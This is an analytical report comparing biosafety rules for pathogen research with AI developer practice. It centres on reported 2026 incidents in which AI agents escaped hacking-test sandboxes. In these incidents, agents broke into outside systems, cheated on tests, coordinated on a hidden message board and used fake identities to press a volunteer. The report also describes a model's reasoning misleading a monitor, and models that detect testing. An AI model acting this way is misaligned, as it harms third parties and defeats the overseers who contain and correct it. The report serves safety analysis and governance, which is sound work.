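Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for replacing the policy within 120 days and suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

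The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took 441 days and is dated July 20. It replaces the list of agents with seven outcomes that an experiment might produce, including making an agent more harmful, easier to transmit, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Work that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, gets no federal money if it could also have serious consequences for society. Reviewers must weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against those consequences. Even so, the two H5N1 projects would probably be ineligible today, because they set out to make a virus more transmissible.

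Suppose a university virologist wants to find out why a strain of bird flu has begun to infect cattle. She does not intend to make it more dangerous, but experts would see a real chance that her experiments might. She must state this in writing before she applies for a federal grant. She and a committee of at least five experts at her university then draft an analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they expand the analysis and add a plan for reducing the risk, which must include changes that keep the experiment outside the ban. A single national review body of officials and outside experts makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days, and the agency then decides. If she gets the grant, the university committee checks the work at least once a year.

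If the virologist's strain becomes more dangerous than she expected, in a way that may fall under the ban, she must stop work immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize or report the change, she and her university could lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern.

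Reviewers can restrict how a researcher shares her findings as well as the methods she uses, because the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms. The plan she agrees to may limit what she shares or require her to alert a journal before she submits a paper. These requirements become conditions of the grant, so she accepts them before she has any results. Journals remain free to publish, though the policy encourages editors to consider stricter review.

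Much of this system was still unfinished in late 2026. Federal agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects that researchers have flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, so some have been on hold since 2025. The American Society for Microbiology objects in its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In a news report relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Both concerns are reasonable, because the effect of a rule about what an experiment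 might produce depends heavily on who makes the prediction.

### Manheim's comparison and the replies

Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that biology is a poor guide to AI, and compares the two on three points. The first is attack surface, meaning the places where a threat can do damage. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defenses and have been studied extensively. AI could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, courts, politics and the economy, few of which were built to resist it. When a commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, Manheim answered that those, too, are fairly fixed targets with their own defenses.

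Second, he argued that mitigation is better developed for pathogens than for AI. Countries spend vast sums on health and can redirect them in a pandemic, decades of work have made laboratory accidents rarer, and a treaty bans biological weapons. He found the equivalent measures for AI poorly understood and almost entirely theoretical. Third, biologists have established standards for safe work and know where to report an outbreak, whereas AI developers had no agreed standards and nobody to report to. This is now partly out of date. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

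In the comments on Manheim's essay, a reader named Steve rejected adding up similarities and differences to reach a verdict. He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different, and pointed out that the question has no answer until someone gives a reason for asking. The two are nearly identical for a discussion of hearts and lungs, but may have little in common for one about films. On this view, a difference between biology and AI counts only against inferences that depend on the two being alike in that respect. Manheim replied that people do make misleading, sweeping claims, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. He did not object to narrower comparisons, and his essay allows that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields.

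Steve's rule is better, and it limits what Manheim's three points can prove. The difference in attack surface is a reason not to expect one kind of defense, like a vaccine, to protect society from AI, but it has no bearing on whether a developer should review a model before publishing the weights. Weak mitigation makes such a review more important, since there is less to fall back on if a dangerous model gets out. AI governance lacked standards when Manheim wrote, but that is no reason not to borrow them from a field that has them.

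Manheim observes that biologists generally follow safety rules because the rules also protect them. This weakens the comparison with AI more than the points in his headings do. If a practice depends on self-protection, its success in biology is weak evidence that AI researchers would follow it.

### What AI developers can borrow from pathogen research

AI developers can adopt the practice of reviewing outputs separately from procedures. Even secure work can produce something nobody should publish, such as a model's weights, a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards, or a data set for training a model to design toxins. A reviewer can ask what a stranger could do with each of these, as the advisory board did with the H5N1 papers. The best time to settle the consequences is before the work starts, as the virologist does when she accepts limits on her findings. A developer could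 write down before training which test results would rule out publishing the weights. Once the model exists, the developer will have spent a great deal of money and have a strong reason to judge the results leniently.

Limits on publication also carry over to AI, where it is easier to give access to some people and not others. In 2012 officials could not find a way to share the H5N1 details with some scientists and withhold them from the rest. The provider of a hosted model can do something close to this by deciding which customers get which abilities. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards. Meeting those standards is better evidence of competence than of good intentions, so the requirement would do most to prevent accidents by careless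 or inexperienced users, who are GovAI's main concern. But if others can develop an ability independently, withholding it only delays them, as with the flu papers.

American pathogen policy is enforced through research grants, so its enforcement would not transfer to frontier AI. A university obeys the 2026 policy because it could lose federal money for up to five years. Frontier AI developers are funded mainly by investment and sales, so the same threat would mean little to them. The policy is also weaker for privately funded biology. The government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, and it can only encourage institutions without federal funds to follow the policy. Universities that receive federal funds must report their privately funded dangerous gain-of-function projects, but the funding ban does not apply to those projects.

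The policy also exempts purely computational research from its ban, including work on software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The ban applies again if a researcher asks for federal money to build the resulting agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government plans to have a group of officials monitor developments in the computational work.

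Slow, case-by-case review also suits frontier AI poorly. A 90-day review is tolerable for a grant that will pay for several years of work. But by Raschka's measure, the leading open-weight model trails the frontier by only about 90 days, so a developer that waited that long could lose most of its lead. OpenAI rolled out its faulty GPT-4o update in two days, and no national panel could examine every such change. Even urgent reviews under the 2026 policy, for emergencies and national security, can take up to 30 days.

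The faster parts of the same policy would suit AI developers better. Every applicant must sign a statement, only the worrying projects go to the national body, and auditors check a sample of the rest. Similarly, an AI developer could have an engineer sign for each routine update and an independent team check a random sample of them. The audits matter most, because an engineer who wants to ship an update has a reason to call it routine.

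## Do AI developers also have hazards inside the laboratory?

Gas in a laboratory endangers the people in the building, whereas most harm from an AI model comes after release. AI developers could object that this contrast is out of date, because in 2026 models under test broke into the computer systems of outside organizations. Each break-in began on a test machine run by the developer, a contractor or a government tester. The hazard was in a particular place at that stage, so laboratory practices for containing dangerous work should have been applicable.

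The tests measured hacking ability. To assess this, a developer gives a new model exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block such work for customers, so that they can measure everything the model can do. Only the sandbox and whatever restraint the model learned in training are then left to prevent an accident.

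### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting flaws in software connected to their sandbox. Anthropic's models used a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. Some testers found out what had happened sooner than others.

| Tester | When the models acted | Who noticed first | When the tester knew |
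|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13, against Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 20 |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, in a search of old records | July 24 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, while gathering records for outside reviewers | August |
| AISI | July 25–28 | AISI's security team | July 28 |

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw that an agent had reached the internet without permission and was using a message board that the agents had improvised. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed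 the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7.

A day later, agents were on the internet again. They searched Hugging Face for answers to their test, ran code on 41 servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19 an alert about its own network led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible, which it made public on July 21.

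Two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, later investigated the agents' behavior. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third,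 an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to the danger of any particular test. Four of the six runs repeated the same exercise against the same company. The search had also missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner had built all four tests. The incidents may therefore owe more to that partner's setup than to how often models misbehave.

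AISI's *Incident Report* covers a separate case, 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The rate is far higher than Anthropic's partly because AISI gave its agents internet access by design and counted failed attempts.

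Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, a much broader category than break-ins (cited in Parekh, *AI*, 2026). METR (2026), however, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents in its own evaluations had hacked anyone.

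### Faulty equipment or misbehaving models?

In July Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, in which the model itself does not act as its makers intended. The company had some good reasons. It had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and the exercise required Claude to attack something. A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all three incidents. The newest of the three models had also stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

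By August 31, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Nine days later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it identified two faults in the models' behavior: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also regretted its strong claims in July about what Claude had believed, because they relied on what Claude had written about itself.

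Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the information they were given. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the company was real but attacked it anyway, on the assumption that it was part of the exercise. In replays, it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself did so in only about 5% of replays from the same point, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

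OpenAI also found misalignment in its own models. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Stuck agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. A few agents refused to join in and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning.

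Both explanations are right about Anthropic's incidents. A sealed sandbox would have prevented them, and a more cautious model would have stopped when it found the sandbox open. The explanations call for different remedies, though, and laboratories have much more experience repairing barriers than changing a hazard's behavior. The nearest laboratory equivalent to retraining a model is substituting a milder hazard, which Berkeley Lab's safety manual ranks alongside elimination as the best kind of control.

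A chemist can measure whether a substitute gas is less toxic, but it is harder for an AI developer to tell whether a new model is safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But models sometimes recognize a simulation and may act differently outside one. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

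Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it. In September, Anthropic said that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

### How the responses compare with laboratory practice

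Berkeley Lab requires anyone who notices a failed control to stop work immediately. Anthropic met this standard on July 23, when it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and halted all its hacking tests the same day, before it had confirmed any break-ins. AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, let their test continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

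OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call in June treated uncertainty as a reason to continue, but under this rule they would stop when unsure, as laboratory staff should.

Halting work does little good if it resumes before anyone understands what went wrong. In early July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The team that had seen it in May could have told them. Berkeley Lab requires a new authorization when work, hazards or controls change significantly. A similar review at OpenAI might have brought the two groups together before work resumed.

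After the July discoveries, both companies did more before resuming work. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation, searched recent records for escapes, and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and on August 31 some of that training was still waiting for manual review. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and paused the final stages of training for its newest models. It now decides case by case which work can resume, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A month later, Parekh reported a second pause.

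Laboratories also have to control what contractors do on their behalf. Anthropic asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept the same rules. Under these rules, testers should verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. They should confirm that the task can be solved, since models given impossible tasks are more likely to exceed the limits of the test. They should phrase those limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no internet access, which may turn out to be false. A monitor should end any run in which the model breaks these limits.

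Anthropic can enforce its rules by withholding its models from testers who do not follow them, much as the Department of Energy makes safety a condition of its contracts with the national laboratories. Anthropic's relationship with outside testers is more awkward, because they are there partly to check the developer. A developer that sets the conditions of a test could make it easier to pass as well as safer to run.

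Anthropic had used another laboratory-style practice, exit criteria, before it knew about any of the incidents. These are conditions that a team must meet before it returns to normal work, much like the agreed conditions for starting an operation in ISM. In April the company made security its overriding goal, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new features, and set strict exit criteria for each team. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, so a team could meet every criterion while a contractor's sandbox remained open to the internet.

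The closest match to laboratory practice also came in April, when Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for roughly a month. A training environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the model's work. If the task is broken or the scoring is easy to fool, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic had been creating environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalizing the model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its real reasons. The company rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, each of which had to be fixed and re-certified before it could enter another training run.

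Re-certification works like the expiring authorizations at Berkeley Lab, and it can also be used for hazards that aren't physical. Human reviewers sometimes weakened it by dismissing correct warnings as false alarms. This left faulty environments in training, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the incidents. Berkeley Lab requires managers to give a reason when they reject a work plan. A developer could require the same of reviewers who dismiss a warning, so that someone else can check the decision.

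### A hazard that can search for a way out

Unlike gas leaking through a hole in a cabinet, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in their containment, and they kept searching after the company repaired the ones they had already used. Developers run such tests many times, which makes it more likely that at least one run will find a flaw. Suppose that a sandbox has a flaw and that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If that run can leave a note for the others, as OpenAI's agents did, they no longer need to find the flaw themselves.

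An agent that can search for a way through also weakens the usual argument for multiple barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in 10,000 times only if their failures are unrelated. An agent that gets through one barrier can use what it finds there against the next, so multiplying the failure rates would be a mistake. OpenAI still recommends several overlapping controls, rightly, because each gives defenders another chance to notice the agent.

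Anthropic's incidents were more like ordinary laboratory accidents, because the way out was already open. But a model, unlike gas, can interfere with the alarm. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews records after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

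Because models respond to language, developers can also control them with instructions, which would have no effect on a toxic gas. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Still, these controls resemble the training and access rules that laboratories rank below ventilation, because they depend on good behavior. AISI draws the same conclusion and wants containment that works even when a model tests the limits of that containment.

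Another difference is that the victims were outsiders. The people who cause a gas leak may smell it or hear a detector in the room. A break-in at another company gives the tester no such warning. The alerts that led OpenAI to intervene on July 5 and July 19 both concerned damage to its own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face took place between them. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for months, until the company looked for them.

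The victims often had no warning either. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first set of incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face detected its attacker but could not identify it. A developer therefore needs to monitor what its models do to others and promptly notify those affected. Anthropic began notifying the three organizations three days after it identified the incidents.

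Hugging Face's CEO, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had also written to OpenAI seeking more information, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

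### Models at work inside the company

A model can also cause harm when staff use it inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, because automating AI research would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to sensitive systems. The paper warns that a model with hidden goals could gather resources or corrupt the development of later models, and that a company could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

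The 2026 incidents support some of this. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety rule that took effect only at release would not have covered it. It was also running without the protections OpenAI gives its customers. The incidents lend less support to the fear that models have hidden goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents also happened during tests, and in everyday work models usually have no instruction to attack anything.

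Stix and colleagues also looked for lessons in other dangerous industries and concluded that the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides were the most relevant, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Such rules often require a risk assessment and limit who may use a substance even inside the organization that develops it. Stix and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI, including tests for hidden goals before internal use, different levels of staff access, and a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment.

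In 2025, they wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". The law has since begun to cover it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. New York's RAISE Act also requires reports to regulators.

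These rules leave large gaps. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must disclose. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Quarterly summaries are also slow. OpenAI's agents went from their first note on the message board to breaking into Hugging Face in two months, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two reports. A regulator can use such summaries to judge whether a company has a sensible system, but someone inside the company must catch emergencies.

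Charnock and colleagues think developers should tell outsiders how long internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal use. Their list also includes who has access, which uses the company forbids, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible, because selling a model doesn't make it safer to use internally.

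Companies have reasons to keep some of these facts private. Details of computing use could reveal a firm's plans to competitors, and a description of its monitors could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. With such access, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's reviewers the same access to internal systems that its employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

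Berkeley Lab would expect some of these answers before work began, and it treats new workers as unauthorized until someone clears them. An AI developer could apply the same default to its own agents. An agent would start with no access to the training process or the weights, and a named person would have to watch it perform a task before allowing it to work alone. The permission would cover only that model and task and would lapse when a new version arrived.

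## Can the danger be classified before the work begins?

The chemist at Berkeley Lab can look up her toxic gas in a catalogue because other people have already studied it, and its properties will be the same in her experiment as in theirs. An AI developer about to start a training run cannot look up the model's abilities, because the model does not exist yet and its abilities will depend partly on choices the developer has yet to make.

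### Agent, dose and quantity

Biologists start with a list of microorganisms, which NIH sorts into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist. Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no vaccine or treatment.

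A risk group describes an organism, whereas a biosafety level describes a laboratory and how people work in it. Their numbers often match, but the University of Illinois warns in its guidance that the two are not equivalent. In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) traces the confusion to earlier editions. According to WHO, the real risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the people doing it.

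To decide what containment HIV needs, a biologist starts with its risk group. The virus is in risk group 3 because it causes a lethal disease that drugs can control. But it does not spread through the air as tuberculosis does, so much of the work can be done at biosafety level 2. The biologist then considers how much virus she will handle and what she will do with it.

| Work with HIV | Containment that NIH recommends |
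|---|---|
| Handling blood or tissue samples | Level 2 |
| Growing research quantities, concentrating the virus, or anything that may create droplets | A level 2 laboratory with additional level 3 practices and equipment |
| Working with industrial volumes | A level 3 laboratory with level 3 practices and equipment |

The virus is the same in every row, and the scientist knows the quantity and procedure before she begins. Even so, NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and the institution's biosafety committee must approve her assessment for many experiments with engineered genetic material.

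For many airborne chemicals, the law sets a numerical limit on the dose, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the limit is 100 parts per million, and a worker breathes air containing 150 parts per million for two hours, 75 for two hours and 50 for four. The average is (2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 parts per million, so the exposure is acceptable. Some substances also have an "action level", usually below the limit. If there is reason to believe that exposure in a laboratory routinely exceeds the action level, OSHA requires the employer to measure it. The main advantage of such a limit is that two inspectors with good instruments will get nearly the same answer.

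### When nobody knows what the substance is

Laboratories also make things that nobody has classified. OSHA's laboratory standard, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), requires employers to assume that a byproduct of unknown composition is hazardous. NIH takes a similar approach to an organism assembled from the genes of several others. It suggests starting from the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. The combination may also be more dangerous than any of its parts, which can justify stricter containment until scientists know more.

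As a further precaution, chemists make a gram first, measure the heat, and increase the amount in steps. A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. A flask twice as wide holds eight times as much material but has only four times the surface to cool it, so a mixture that warms slightly in a test tube may explode in a drum.

An AI developer can copy the pessimistic assumption. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. Starting small is harder. A developer can train smaller models first and extrapolate, and Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin between the model under test and one that might be dangerous, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training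 method. But in Anthropic (2026), a running log of changes to the policy, the company concedes that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. A chemist can also limit the harm a new compound might do by making only a gram of it, but a finished model has its full capabilities in its first test.

### What a test can miss

Developers learn most of what a model can do by testing it after training, when the hazard already exists. Success on a test shows that the model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or too few times. If a model solves a dangerous problem on 5% of attempts (an invented figure), a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, while one who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of seeing at least one success.

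When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had run some tests without basic techniques, such as taking the best of many attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it had probably not seriously underestimated its models, but a determined attacker would very likely have used those techniques.

A correct assessment can also go out of date. Biologists have this problem with mutated strains, and NIH advises them to consider higher containment if a mutant is more hazardous than its parent strain. But an AI model can become more capable without a change to its weights, when somebody connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it.

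Some models can also tell when they are being tested, as happened in the simulations that followed the break-ins of 2026, and may act differently as a result. Chemists do not have this problem, because a detector's presence does not change how a gas reacts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as one reason the company cannot guarantee it will always be able to show they are safe. For models that could largely automate AI research, it recommends very high standards of evidence, since AI systems may by then be producing much of that evidence.

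### AI Safety Levels, from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that AI regulation could draw on the American biosafety manual. That September, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy placed older and weaker systems at ASL-1 and then-current models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe or could act with some autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it had ASL-3 models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

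Early readers noticed a weakness in Anthropic's borrowing of biosafety levels. Biologists could name the pathogens that belonged at each level because people had already caught them, but Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, so its higher levels were speculative. *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* made a different criticism, arguing that a developer should search for dangers systematically and get as close as possible to covering all of them. Nobody can tell how close a list of dangers is to complete, but a systematic search will still find some that an informal one misses. Ziosi and colleagues also caution against taking comfort in a short list, since the parts of AI risk management where they found few open problems may be the parts that people understand least.

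The second version of the policy, in October 2024, loosened the tests. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called it "more flexible and nuanced". The term ASL, which had covered both models and safeguards, now referred only to safeguards. Capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance, determined when a model needed stronger safeguards. Staff now had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running tests named in the policy. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work.

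A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the change, objected that "practically nothing is predefined". The critic said employees would design the tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive who had every incentive to release the model. Anthropic was right that tests go out of date, but fixing a test in advance limits the discretion of people who want a particular answer. Anthropic could have kept some of that protection by updating the questions but fixing the pass mark before each round.

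In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The lack of discrete levels is a deeper problem for the analogy than the missing list. A model may rival experts in biology and still be poor at running a research project. Berkeley Lab assigns each activity the level of its worst hazard, which is tolerable because an activity is usually narrow. Doing the same with a general-purpose model would impose the precautions for its most dangerous capability on all of its harmless uses.

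Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because of competition from other developers. The July version keeps the ASL labels for safeguards already in use. For more capable future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about risk, and which attackers that argument should cover, rather than a specific list of controls, which Anthropic calls "overly rigid". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and complained that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

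In one way, Anthropic's new approach is closer to biosafety than its old one, because the CDC's manual also centers on a fresh assessment of each project. But a biologist's assessment begins with a list of known agents and ends with one of four established sets of precautions. Anthropic's future assessments will have neither the list nor the established precautions, which makes the quality of the argument, and who judges it, much more important.

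### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organized, evidence-backed argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk when used in a particular way. A safety case consists of an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who should presume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

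Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free account. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. To support this, it lists the abilities that would be dangerous and provides test results, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of how much tools and prompts might improve the model. If the model improves more than forecast, the argument no longer holds and the developer must write a new one.

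Experience alone could never confirm a target like that. If an event has not happened in *n* years, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take some 30 million years without a disaster, so the number has to come from the argument. Nuclear engineers build such estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

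Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics blamed design rules for letting companies comply without thinking about safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report the objection that safety cases can also give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

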